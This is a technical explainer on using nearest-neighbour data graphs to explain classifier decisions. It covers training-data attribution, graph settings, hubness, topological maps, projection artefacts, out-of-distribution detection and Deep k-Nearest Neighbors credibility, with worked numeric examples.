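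The advantage also depends on the size of the group. With up to 500 photographs removed, the neighbours and the 10,000-network datamodels each flipped 23% of the images, against 16% for TRAK. Removing 1,280 photographs takes out about a quarter of a class, which could weaken the network on that class generally. When fewer than 200 removals were allowed, similarity between gradients worked better than MoCo neighbours. Datamodels based on 300,000 networks beat the neighbours on removal, but were only slightly ahead on changing labels. Fewer than 30 wrong labels flipped 50% of the images for datamodels and 47% for neighbours.

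Singla and colleagues repeated the removal test on 30 ImageNet photographs. Removing fewer than 130 neighbours flipped the prediction for 16 of them, and TRAK needed many more removals. But they trained only one network at each step, so some borderline predictions may have flipped by chance. The comparison between the methods is still informative because the same noise affected both.

An embedding that a ResNet-9 learned with labels was less useful for choosing which examples to remove than one that the same architecture learned without labels, using MoCo. Neural collapse may be the reason, since training with labels can erase the differences between photographs in the same class. This is the most important result for someone who builds a data graph from the classifier itself, because the classifier's embedding is also learned with labels.

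Embeddings from networks trained on ImageNet also predicted influence very well for CIFAR-10, although they came from a different dataset, architecture and training method. They can do this because different networks learn much the same things from the same photographs. But they contain no information about the particular network whose decision needs explaining, so their neighbours would be the same for every classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They can therefore predict training influence without reflecting which images that network represents as similar.

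### Contributions that add up exactly

Some attribution methods give each training example a share of the network's output, and the shares add up exactly. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* does this by expressing the score for each class as a weighted sum over the training set. The derivation applies to a last layer without constants, trained to a minimum with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w_c\rVert^2$ on its weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

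$$w_c=\sum_i\alpha_{i,c}\,h_i,\qquad \alpha_{i,c}=\frac{y_{i,c}-p_{i,c}}{2\lambda n},$$

for the usual classification loss. Here $h_i$ is the last embedding of training example $i$, $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if its label is $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,c}$ is the network's probability for $c$. The score for a test input with embedding $h$ is then

$$w_c\cdot h=\sum_i\alpha_{i,c}\,(h_i\cdot h).$$

The formula is a similarity vote that gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the network. A cat that the network gives a 0.5 probability of being a cat counts five times as much as an equally similar cat with a probability of 0.9.

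The shares describe exactly how the current score is composed, but they don't show what it would have been with different data. If an analyst deletes one of the five cats in boxes and retrains the last layer, the network becomes less confident about the other four. Their values of $1-p$ and their shares rise, which makes up for much of the deleted cat's contribution. Full retraining would also change the embeddings.

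Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2025), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, compared representer points, influence functions and TracIn with their own method, HD-Explain. TracIn uses gradients to estimate how much, in total, the training steps on each example reduced the loss on the test input. HD-Explain compares inputs by their features and by how the network's probabilities respond to small changes in them. The researchers added noise to a training image or flipped it horizontally, then checked whether each method returned the original as an explanation. With added noise, HD-Explain returned the original more than 80% of the time, while the older methods did so about 10% of the time.

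The test treats the original image as the ideal explanation, so it measures proximity. A search for the most similar pixels would also find the original of a slightly noisy image. If the original is one of many similar cats, removing it and retraining would probably change nothing. The test did reveal a practical weakness of the older methods, which often returned the same few images for every input with the same predicted class. This may be partly because the comparisons applied influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer.

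### Language models

Park and colleagues found that similarity and influence conflicted in a language model with 300 million parameters. They used a benchmark for finding the training texts from which the model learned a fact, where a text counts as correct if it states the fact. BM25, which searches by shared words, did better than TRAK. But when the researchers removed the texts selected by TRAK and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell more than when they removed the texts listed as correct in the benchmark. The model had evidently learned some facts from texts that do not state them outright, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of influence.

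Later benchmarks have not settled which kind of method is best. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts. It includes similarity between a model's internal representations as a baseline, not as an attribution method. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls earlier conclusions conflicting, because BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. It also cites a 2021 comparison in which simple similarity matched influence functions on text classification.

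Gradient methods disagree even with one another. Schoenegger and Roth found negligible rank correlation between simple gradient similarity and a version that includes the Hessian. They argue that such methods can still agree on which of two documents matters more, because one method's scores predicted fairly well which document the other ranked higher. However, they fitted a separate prediction rule for each test document, and the rule could reverse the order, so a method that ranked every document in the opposite order would count as perfectly predictable.

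If the rule is right for 75% of pairs, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings must be about 0.5 or −0.5. An average correlation near zero then means the two methods agree for some test documents and rank the training data in opposite orders for others. That would be a serious problem for anyone replacing one method with the other.

### When neighbours and influence estimates disagree

Disagreement with influence functions is weak evidence against a data graph. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.03 between influence functions and datamodel scores, compared with −0.03 for random scores. Outperforming influence functions, as MARGIN did at finding flipped labels, is likewise weak evidence in a graph's favor.

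The theory behind an estimate is also an unreliable guide to its quality. For image generators, *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* reports that design choices without theoretical justification beat earlier methods by a large margin, both on the datamodeling score and in tests that changed the training data. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. TRAK with 20 networks scored 0.27 on CIFAR-10 in Park and colleagues' paper, but 0.15 in Singla and colleagues'.

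Retraining gives stronger evidence if the analyst removes the neighbours as a group and repeats the test enough times. It also helps to compare the results with those from removing an equally large random group from the same class. If the output changes just as often, the neighbours mattered no more than other examples of that class. Even a positive result shows only that the group mattered for networks trained in this way, and the weights given to individual neighbours could still be arbitrary.

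Some questions can be answered without knowing how training examples influenced the network. An engineer who finds that a finished network has mistaken a cat in a box for a dog may want to know which other photographs it is likely to get wrong. The parameters are fixed, so what the network would have learned from other data doesn't matter. The photograph's nearest neighbours in the network's embedding are a sensible place to look, and the engineer can check them by running the network on each one.

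## How the explanation changes when the graph is built differently

A photograph's nearest neighbours depend on the settings of the graph as well as on the network. Changing $k$ or the similarity measure doesn't alter the network or its output, so any resulting change in the explanation comes from the graph. Changing the layer can reflect a real difference within the network, because each layer computes something different and the neighbours found there may describe that layer correctly.

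### The number of neighbours

Suppose that a network outputs "cat" for a test photograph whose seven nearest training photographs are these:

| Rank | Cosine | Label | Votes for "cat" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | cat | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | cat | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.92 | dog | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.91 | dog | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 0.90 | cat | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | dog | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | 0.88 | dog | 3 of 7 |

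With $k=3$ the vote is "cat" by two to one, and with $k=7$ it is "dog" by four to three. Weighting the votes by similarity doesn't change the result for $k=7$, because the seven cosines are so close together that "cat" still gets only 2.79 out of 6.39, or 0.44. An analyst would therefore report that the graph's vote matches the network's prediction with three neighbours but not with seven.

The same choice affects a check for wrong labels. If the photograph in the middle is itself a training example labelled "cat", the share of its neighbours with a different label rises from 1/3 to 4/7, which could be enough for the check to flag it as suspicious.

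Tests on whole datasets can miss this problem. Dong, Boström and colleagues found that $k$ affected accuracy much less than the layer did, but accuracy can stay the same while some photographs change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. For a single decision, it is more informative to report the values of $k$ at which the answer holds, which here are 1, 2, 3 and 5.

### The similarity measure

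Neighbours can also swap places when the analyst measures distance differently. Embeddings often vary far more in some directions than in others, and whitening evens this out by rescaling every direction to the same variance. The straight-line distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)},$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. Suppose that an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and that the test photograph is at $(0,0)$. A training photograph at $(6,0)$ is 6 away and one at $(0,2)$ is 2 away. After whitening the distances are 0.6 and 2, so the nearest neighbour changes. If the first number separates cats from dogs, whitening has played down the difference that matters most to the decision. If it records the brightness of the picture, whitening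 has removed a distraction.

Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, measured how far two distances can disagree on real data. They described each person's brain recording by a table of correlations between parts of the brain or between electrodes. To compare two people, they subtracted one table from the other and computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which give the size of the difference along independent directions. The two distances are

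$$d_F=\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad d_T=\tfrac12\sum_i|\lambda_i|.$$

The Frobenius distance $d_F$ gives extra weight to large differences, whereas the trace distance $d_T$ weights all differences equally. If one person's difference from a patient has eigenvalues of 0.3 and −0.3, then $d_F$ is 0.42 and $d_T$ is 0.30. If another person's has four eigenvalues of 0.1 and four of −0.1, then $d_F$ is 0.28 and $d_T$ is 0.40. The second person is therefore the patient's nearer neighbour by $d_F$, but the first is nearer by $d_T$.

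For each distance, Amoroso and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that works from similarities to training examples. They used structural brain scans (215 people, with or without Alzheimer's disease), functional scans (871 people, with or without autism) and EEG recordings (65 people, with or without Alzheimer's disease). The overlap in the table is the number of people on both lists of ten neighbours, divided by the number on at least one list. The researchers measured the importance of each part of the brain by suppressing it and recording the change in the classifier's output. The last column compares the two classifiers' importance rankings.

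| Data | AUC, Frobenius | AUC, trace | Neighbour overlap | Correlation of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural scans | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Functional scans | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| EEG | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

An overlap of 0.23 means that the two lists shared fewer than four of their ten people on average, even though the two classifiers performed almost equally well. On the functional scans, the classifiers also gave different labels to about 13% of people.

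These classifiers are not deep networks, and each distance produced its own classifier, so the differences in importance and labels do not come from a fixed model. The neighbour lists do come from fixed data, but in that data, pairs of people with the same diagnosis were barely closer than other pairs. In the last layer of a trained image network, where photographs of one class cluster, a change of distance would more often replace one cat photograph with another. That would leave the neighbours' vote unchanged, but the user would still see different photographs.

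Greater agreement between two graphs does not necessarily mean that the graphs are better. In a further experiment, Amoroso and colleagues removed random parts of the brain from the data until only 10% remained. On the functional scans, the neighbour overlap between the two distances rose from 0.23 to 0.56. But the data lost much of the information about the diagnosis, with the AUC falling from about 0.70 to below 0.60, and the two classifiers agreed on 76% of labels instead of 87%. An analyst who compresses embeddings before building a graph should therefore check that the shorter embeddings still predict the network's output, even if the neighbours have become more stable.

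### Whether the neighbours depend on the network

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021) proposed minimum requirements for a similarity measure, including a randomisation test. The researcher ranks the training examples by similarity to a test input, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and ranks the examples again. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure depends little on what the network learned.

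Similarity between raw pixels fails the randomisation test by definition, because it never uses the network being explained. Neighbours from any other network's embedding fail for the same reason, including the MoCo neighbours that did well in Singla and colleagues' removal test. The randomisation test therefore checks whether an explanation depends on the network being explained, and useful methods can fail it.

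Passing the test is only a first step, because a measure can depend heavily on the weights and still leave out the part of the embedding that the last layer uses.

The other two requirements concern the examples that a measure retrieves. In the identical class test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the network predicted. The identical subclass test is harder because the measure has to pick up a distinction that is missing from the training labels. The researcher merges several classes into one before training, for example cats and dogs into "pet", and then checks whether the example retrieved for a cat is also a cat.

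The cosine between gradients of the loss did best across the tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Measures that used plain dot products did poorly because a dot product grows with the length of the vectors. Suppose the test embedding is $(1,0)$, a cat is at $(1,0.1)$ and a dog is at $(3,4)$. The dot products are 1 for the cat and 3 for the dog, so the dog ranks first. The cosines are 0.995 for the cat and 0.6 for the dog, so the cat ranks first.

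A measure can fail the subclass test and still be faithful to the embedding. If the network has erased the difference between cats and dogs, a faithful measure should return cats and dogs at random. A measure that always returned cats for a cat would pass, but it would be describing something other than the embedding. The class test has the opposite weakness at the last layer, where neural collapse lets almost any neighbour pass.

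### Examples that are everyone's neighbour

The long dog embedding at $(3,4)$ would also come first for many other test photographs. Similarly, with ordinary distances, when embeddings have many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, become neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied this effect in *Hubs in Space*.

They count how many inputs have a given point $x$ among their $k$ nearest, and call the count $N_k(x)$. Its average is always $k$, because every input names exactly $k$ neighbours. The measure of hubness is the skewness of the counts,

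$$S_{N_k}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k-k)^3\big]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Take six photographs with $k=1$. If the counts are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, they are symmetrical around 1 and the skewness is 0. If one photograph is the nearest neighbour of four others, the counts might be 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The variance is then 2, the average cubed deviation is 4, and the skewness is $4/2^{1.5}$, or 1.41.

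Hubs arise because some points are close to the centre of the data. The squared distance between a test input $q$ and a training example $x$ is

$$\lVert x-q\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot q .$$

If embeddings have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, the term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ has a variance of $2d$ across the training examples, and $2\,x\cdot q$ has a variance of about $4d$. About a third of the variation in squared distance therefore comes from $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which is the same for every test input, so an example near the centre has an advantage in every search. In two dimensions this hardly matters if the data are dense, because the nearest examples are very close to the input. In hundreds of dimensions even the nearest example is far away, and the advantage can determine how the examples rank.

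Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so an embedding of 512 numbers may behave like a much shorter one. The strength of the effect has to be checked for each network, which is easy because $N_k$ can be computed from the finished neighbour lists alone.

If 10,000 test photographs each get five neighbours, there are 50,000 places to fill. A training photograph that fills 1,000 of them is of little help in explaining any one test photograph. Other training photographs may never appear, so a user browsing the explanations will not find their wrong labels. The older attribution methods that Sarvmaili and colleagues tested also kept selecting the same training examples, though most of them used gradients rather than distances.

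Hubs also affect regions. If the analyst makes the edges undirected, a hub keeps an edge to every input that had it as a neighbor, and it can link groups that have no other connection. GTDA forms its groups from the connected pieces of the data graph, so a single hub can join two sets of photographs into one region.

### Slices and overlap

Maps also have their own settings. In the earlier example of GTDA's splitting, a photograph at 0.52 was in both halves because the overlap $r$ was 0.1. With the suggested value of 0.01, the lower half ends at 0.504 and the photograph belongs only to the upper half. If no other photograph was in both halves, the link between the two groups disappears.

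Plain Mapper, which slices the data in fixed steps, gave a much less complete map of Imagenette than GTDA did. Liu and colleagues report that Mapper provided no information on about 28% of the photographs (some 3,750 of 13,394) and missed the seven cars labelled "cassette player". Someone using only that map would have had no reason to suspect those labels. As on the Swiss roll, though, GTDA's merging and linking steps may account for part of the difference.

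For GTDA, Liu and colleagues state that "useful results arise from a wide range of parameters". They recommend first choosing the maximum group size $K$ and the smallest range $d$ to get a manageable number of nodes, then adjusting the overlap until no piece of the map is too large, and finally using $s_1$ and $s_2$ to remove tiny nodes and pieces. This is a sensible way to get a readable map, but two useful maps can still place the same photograph in different regions, which matters when explaining a single decision. A stricter test would rebuild the map at several settings and count how often a photograph is grouped with the same other photographs.

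*TopoAct*, an earlier tool that uses Mapper, shows how much the choice of settings can affect individual findings. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) passed 300,000 ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. At each of nine layers, they took the vector of numbers that the network computed for one randomly chosen patch of each photograph. The lens was the length of this vector, which they cut into 70 slices with an overlap of 20%, 30% or 50%. For the radius within which the clustering algorithm counts points as close, they either used 1,000 at every layer or adapted the value to the data, which gave radii from 260 to 1,750. The three overlaps and two ways of setting the radius give six maps for each layer.

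They looked for forks, where a path in the map divides in two. At one layer, a fork led from a group of 381 patches to animal legs on one branch and human faces on the other. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the tool produced two forks at the last layer, one between horses and deer and one between frogs and cats.

The published map for horses and deer uses 40 slices with 20% overlap, while the one for frogs and cats uses 100 slices with 40% overlap. A reader can't tell whether either fork would appear at the other's settings. This weakens one of the proposed uses. Rathore and colleagues suggest that the network begins to distinguish two classes at the layer where a fork first appears, and that engineers could use this to decide where to widen the network. But if a fork depends on the slices, its absence from an earlier layer may only mean that the slices were wrong for that layer.

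They acknowledge most of this. They write that further analysis is needed to establish how stable the results are when the input images or sampled patches change, and that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. They think only automatic tuning would solve this, and they call it an open problem. The existing theory makes assumptions about the data's distribution that they could not verify for a network's embeddings.

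### Looking at every scale

One response to arbitrary settings is to examine all of them. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) starts with every input as its own cluster and gradually raises a distance threshold until only one cluster is left. Two clusters merge as soon as any point in one is within the threshold of any point in the other, as in single-linkage clustering, a much older method. A grouping that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is less likely to result from one lucky setting.

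They applied this to a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 96% accuracy, using 200 test photographs, 20 from each class. To compare the clusters $C_k$ with the true classes $T_j$ among $N$ inputs, they used two measures:

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_k\max_j|C_k\cap T_j|,\qquad \text{homogeneity}=\frac1N\sum_j\max_k|T_j\cap C_k|.$$

Purity is high when clusters do not mix classes, and homogeneity is high when each class stays in one cluster. If each of the 200 photographs is its own cluster, purity is 1 but homogeneity is 10/200, or 0.05.

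| Layer | Clusters | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 181 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 (last) | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Photographs of the same class group together abruptly between layers 9 and 10. A region drawn at layer 9 would usually hold one or two photographs, while one drawn at layer 11 could hold most of a class.

However, the table shows each layer only at the threshold Athreya and Rosen chose, the one with the highest value of 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Computing this score requires the true labels. The figures show how well the clusters can match the classes at the best threshold, which is a fair way to compare layers, but they do not show that an analyst without labels would find that threshold.

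The results also depend on which photographs go into the graph. Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis with ten samples of 200 photographs. At the last layer, the number of clusters varied from 18 to 52. After a filter hid the smallest clusters, the number was always 9 or 10, close to the number of classes. The broad division into classes is therefore stable, but the small clusters change from sample to sample, and these are the most likely to look like special cases worth explaining.

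The number did not stabilize with larger samples either. It rose from 23 with 250 photographs to 138 with 500 and 464 with 2,000, although the network's accuracy hardly changed. Athreya and Rosen attribute the growth to isolated points that join a cluster late, and hide these points with the same filter. They also note that the chosen threshold can jump between two that score almost equally, which might contribute to the growth. They leave a systematic study of the threshold to future work.

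The number of photographs sampled from each class also affected the graph. When a class had at least 15 photographs, on average more than 90% of them were in one cluster. For classes with five or fewer, the average was around 80%. With the filter on, a class with very few photographs could be missing from the graph even though the network still recognised it.

### Drawing the graph on a page

Most people see a data graph as dots on a flat page, and flattening it can change which dots look close. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. Four such points need three dimensions, and ten need nine. Under neural collapse, the class averages of a CIFAR-10 network approach this arrangement of ten equally distant points. Any flat drawing must place some of these classes closer together than others, so a viewer may conclude that the network represents cats as more similar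 to dogs than to ships when the embedding has no such pattern.

The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP find which points are neighbours in the full embedding, then move dots around the page until neighbours lie close together. Distances between far-apart groups have little influence on the result, so the width of a gap between groups means little.

The number of neighbours each point is linked to can create groups by itself. Suppose six points lie almost evenly spaced on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.2. If each point is linked to its nearest neighbour, they form three separate pairs, which a drawing based on that graph could show as three clusters. With two neighbours each, they form a single connected group. Athreya and Rosen warn that t-SNE and UMAP are also partly random and very sensitive to such settings, so apparent clusters can be artefacts. They compute their own clusters in the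 full embedding and use a flat projection only to position the dots.

A drawing can also hide a group. Rathore and colleagues marked the patches from the fork between legs and faces on t-SNE and UMAP drawings, and found them scattered throughout. Either the drawings had lost the fork or it was an artifact of Mapper. To find out which, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. PCA of all 300,000 patches showed no fork. But PCA of only about 86,000 patches from the surrounding part of the embedding separated the fork from its neighbours, and the researchers conclude that it is real.

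This is good evidence that the drawing depends on which points go into it. It is weaker evidence for the fork, because a clustering algorithm selected those patches for being close together, and groups selected that way tend to stand out from their surroundings.

Even a perfect drawing of a graph would reproduce the graph's faults. In *KG-Neighbor*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied cases where neighbours in an embedding do not match in content. They embedded 20,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, each labelled with one of 20 topics, and drew them with UMAP. When they used the language model BERT for the embedding, more than 60% of the questions had a different label from the most common one among their 15 nearest neighbours in the drawing. BERT had not been trained on these labels, so this is not the error rate of a classifier, but it shows how misleading a map can be if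 the reader assumes that nearby items share a topic.

Four questions were selected with a newer embedding model because each one's 15 neighbours all shared a single label that differed from its own. A language model was then asked whether each question's text supported its own label and whether it supported the neighbours' label.

| Question | Its label | Neighbours' label | Supported by the text |
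|---|---|---|---|
| Reading java .properties file from bash | bash | spring | Its own |
| Trying to get rsync to copy files back to svn | osx | svn | The neighbours' |
| DB backup problem with Spring/Hibernate | spring | hibernate | Both |
| How come it is so expensive? | ajax | magento | Neither |

Counting conflicting neighbours does not distinguish between the four, but only the second is a clear label error. A language model made these judgements and no human checked them, although a reader can confirm most of them from the questions alone.

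Kim, Jeong and colleagues also changed the graph. They had a language model extract simple facts from each item and shortened the distance between items that shared facts:

$$D'_{ij}=D_{ij}\,(1-\alpha S_{ij}).$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings, $S_{ij}$ is the overlap of their facts, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Across four text and image datasets, the correction made points drawn near each other more likely to share a label, especially with weaker embedding models. The reported gains are the best over all values of $\alpha$, and the researchers used the labels to find them. At high values of $\alpha$, the correction kept replacing neighbours without a matching improvement in label agreement.

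The corrected graph may well be better for browsing a collection, but it is a worse explanation of a network because the shared facts come from a different model. If BERT places a question about bash among questions about Spring, an accurate graph of BERT's embedding should leave it there.

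## What neighbours show for altered and unfamiliar inputs

However it is set up, a k-nearest-neighbour graph gives every input $k$ neighbours. If a network trained only to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of a ship, it still has to output one of the two, and the search still returns the five most similar training photographs, even if their cosines are only 0.39 to 0.43. If all five are cats, the vote for "cat" is 1. The real cat in the earlier example had much closer neighbours, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.95, but its vote was only about 0.8 because one of them was a dog.

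The vote hides the difference because it rescales the weights to add up to one, which removes information about how similar the neighbours are overall. To get a warning, the analyst has to look at the similarities before rescaling.

### Distance to the neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training example. The method takes embeddings from the second-to-last layer and divides each by its length, so the distance depends only on the cosine:

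$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\,s(z_i,z_j)} .$$

With $k=5$, the distance is 0.55 for the cat and 1.10 for the ship. The method flags an input as unfamiliar if the distance is above a threshold. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie relatively far from the training data.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by computing the same distance for $n$ reference examples, sorting them and taking the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 9,500th distance, so 5% of the reference examples lie beyond it. The false alarm rate on new photographs may exceed 5% if the reference examples come from the training set, where neural collapse can make the distances unusually small. Using photographs held out from training avoids this problem.

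The threshold limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar inputs that go unnoticed. A network that separates cats from dogs by the shape of their ears might place a fox among the cats. The fox's distance would then accurately describe the embedding, but it would be too small to show that the fox is unfamiliar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 that classified an 8 as a 3. The nearest training 3s did not look much like the 8, and in the embedding the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. Someone who saw only neighbours from the predicted class would have missed that the 2s were closer. The paper uses neighbours to explain such cases and a separate measure to detect them. It reports an AUC of 0.89 for detection with the digits 6 to 9 as the unfamiliar inputs. Even on simple handwritten digits, a familiar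 digit scored as more suspicious than an unfamiliar one in about 11% of pairs.

The labels of the neighbours can add information to the distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest example within each class, then takes the smallest of these distances and subtracts the average for the other classes. A photograph that is 2 away from the cats and 6 away from the other classes on average gets −4. One with distances of 4 and 4.5 gets −0.5, which suggests that it doesn't clearly belong to any class. But a photograph with distances of 8 and 12 also gets −4, although it is four times as far from the cats as the first one. The difference therefore can't replace the ordinary distance, and the paper uses it as an additional term.

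Detecting unfamiliar inputs may not require individual neighbours. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) compares the cosine distance to the $k$-th neighbour with several other scores, including the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. According to its full title, a multi-scale version of the Mahalanobis method performs best, and CenterLoss, which trains a network to pull each class towards its centre, harms detection. If CenterLoss does have this effect, neural collapse may hurt detection in a similar way.

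### Reconstruction error and the number of neighbours

NNK, which reconstructs an input from its neighbours, offers two further warning signs. One is the error that remains after the reconstruction. At the best weights, the formula for the error simplifies to

$$1-\sum_{j}\theta_jK_{ij} .$$

Suppose that NNK keeps only one neighbour for each of two inputs:

| Similarity to the neighbour | Weight before rescaling | Weight after rescaling | Error |
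|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.64 |

The explanations look equally strong after rescaling, but the second reconstruction is much worse. Shekkizhar and Ortega suggest that the reconstruction error could help detect when new data differ from the training data, but they did not test this.

Shekkizhar and Ortega examined the number of neighbours that NNK keeps. Using Wide-ResNet-28-10, they compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with computer-generated images and adversarial images, which are changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Both kinds of artificial image had fewer neighbours on average than the real photographs. They suggest that these images fall in areas where few training images span the space.

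However, a low count can have other causes. An ordinary cat photo surrounded by near-identical training photos may also keep only one neighbour. The reconstruction error could separate the two cases, as in the table. Shekkizhar and Ortega plotted the distributions of the counts but did not report how often a count would correctly identify an individual image, so their result describes groups of images and is not yet a usable detector.

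### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and credibility

Distances and reconstruction errors at a single layer cannot show whether the rest of the network supports its answer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours at every layer and check their labels. For an input $x$ and a possible class $j$, they count the neighbours with a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda: i\ne j\}\big| .$$

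Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. They also compute this count for a set of examples held out from training, using each example's true label. If $A$ is the list of these counts, the support for class $j$ is the share of them that are at least as high as the input's count:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{a\in A: a\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|} .$$

The method predicts the class with the most support and calls that support the credibility of the prediction.

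Suppose the method finds a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each of four layers, and the 40 neighbours are 30 cats, 7 dogs and 3 horses. Ten of them disagree with "cat". If 50 of 1,000 held-out examples have ten or more disagreeing neighbours, the support for "cat" is 50/1,000, or 0.05. For "dog" there are 33 disagreeing neighbours, and if only one held-out example has at least that many, the support is 0.001. The method predicts "cat", the label with the most support, with a credibility of 0.05.

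Papernot and McDaniel define confidence separately, as one minus the second-highest support. Confidence here is 0.999, so no other class fits nearly as well as "cat", but the low credibility means that "cat" doesn't fit well either.

A credibility of 0.05 means that only 5% of the held-out examples had at least as much disagreement among their neighbours, not that the prediction has a 5% chance of being right. Rejecting every input at or below 0.05 should therefore discard at most about 5% of new photographs of the same kind as the held-out examples, many of them correctly classified.

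The method also counts every layer equally. If the ten neighbours at the last layer are all dogs and the 30 at earlier layers are all cats, the network would probably output "dog", but the method would predict "cat" with a credibility of 0.05. An analyst who wants to explain the network should therefore look at the counts for each layer as well as the total.

In the 2018 experiments, with 75 neighbours per layer, the method was about as accurate as the original networks on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs. For two of the networks, Papernot and McDaniel also measured the average credibility on unfamiliar inputs and compared it with the network's average probability for its chosen class:

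| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Credibility | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed letters | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 0.18 | 0.33 |

They conclude that credibility is the better guide. But the two columns use different scales, and dividing every probability by five would also lower the averages without improving detection. It is more useful to compare each score with its value on ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* and found an average credibility of 0.66 for ordinary MNIST digits, so the letters' 0.06 is unusually low.

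Papernot and McDaniel also found mislabelled or ambiguous images in both MNIST and SVHN by looking for test images with high credibility for a class other than the recorded one.

### Changing a photograph to test an explanation

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to suggest an experiment. An earlier study of racial bias had found that a network trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel displayed the ten nearest training photographs from that class, which showed seven black and three white players. The basketballs resembled the football in colour and position, so they suspected the ball had contributed to the prediction.

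When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the photograph to remove the ball, the output changed to "racket". This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because it shows that the prediction depended on something the crop changed. Cropping also alters the size and position of everything else, so painting over the ball would have been a cleaner test. They suggest that the ball may add to the explanation based on skin colour, not replace it.

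The neighbours themselves were weaker evidence because the search covered only the predicted class, so it would have returned ten basketball photographs whatever the input showed.

### Adversarial images

Papernot and McDaniel tested their neighbour method on three sets of adversarial images for each dataset. Two of the MNIST sets each reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%. The neighbour method classified 94.4% of the images in one of these sets correctly, but only 16.8% in the other. For traffic signs, its accuracy ranged from 13.6% to 74.5%.

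The method could recover some correct answers because the early layers still placed many altered images near training examples of the right class. In later layers, the neighbours gradually changed to the wrong class. Most of the altered images had a credibility below 0.5, but so did many ordinary images, so this threshold is a weak way to tell them apart.

In a harder test, Papernot and McDaniel altered images to mislead the neighbour search. This misled the method on 19.6% of the MNIST digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They argue that the images that misled it looked ambiguous or had come to resemble the wrong digit, in which case the neighbours were partly right.

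Shekkizhar and Ortega showed some adversarial CIFAR-10 images whose NNK neighbours came from another class. The changes to the pixels were barely visible, but the changes to the embeddings were much larger. They chose these images as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

Anirudh and colleagues also used MARGIN, their method for finding wrong labels, to detect adversarial images. They built a graph of 2,000 MNIST test images, half of them adversarial, and linked images with similar embeddings. They measured how unusual each image was within the whole set and how much it differed from training examples of its predicted class. After MARGIN's filter, these scores separated adversarial from ordinary images better than the same measures did without the graph. With the stronger of two kinds of alteration, the scores of the two groups overlapped slightly, among images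 that were very unusual to begin with.

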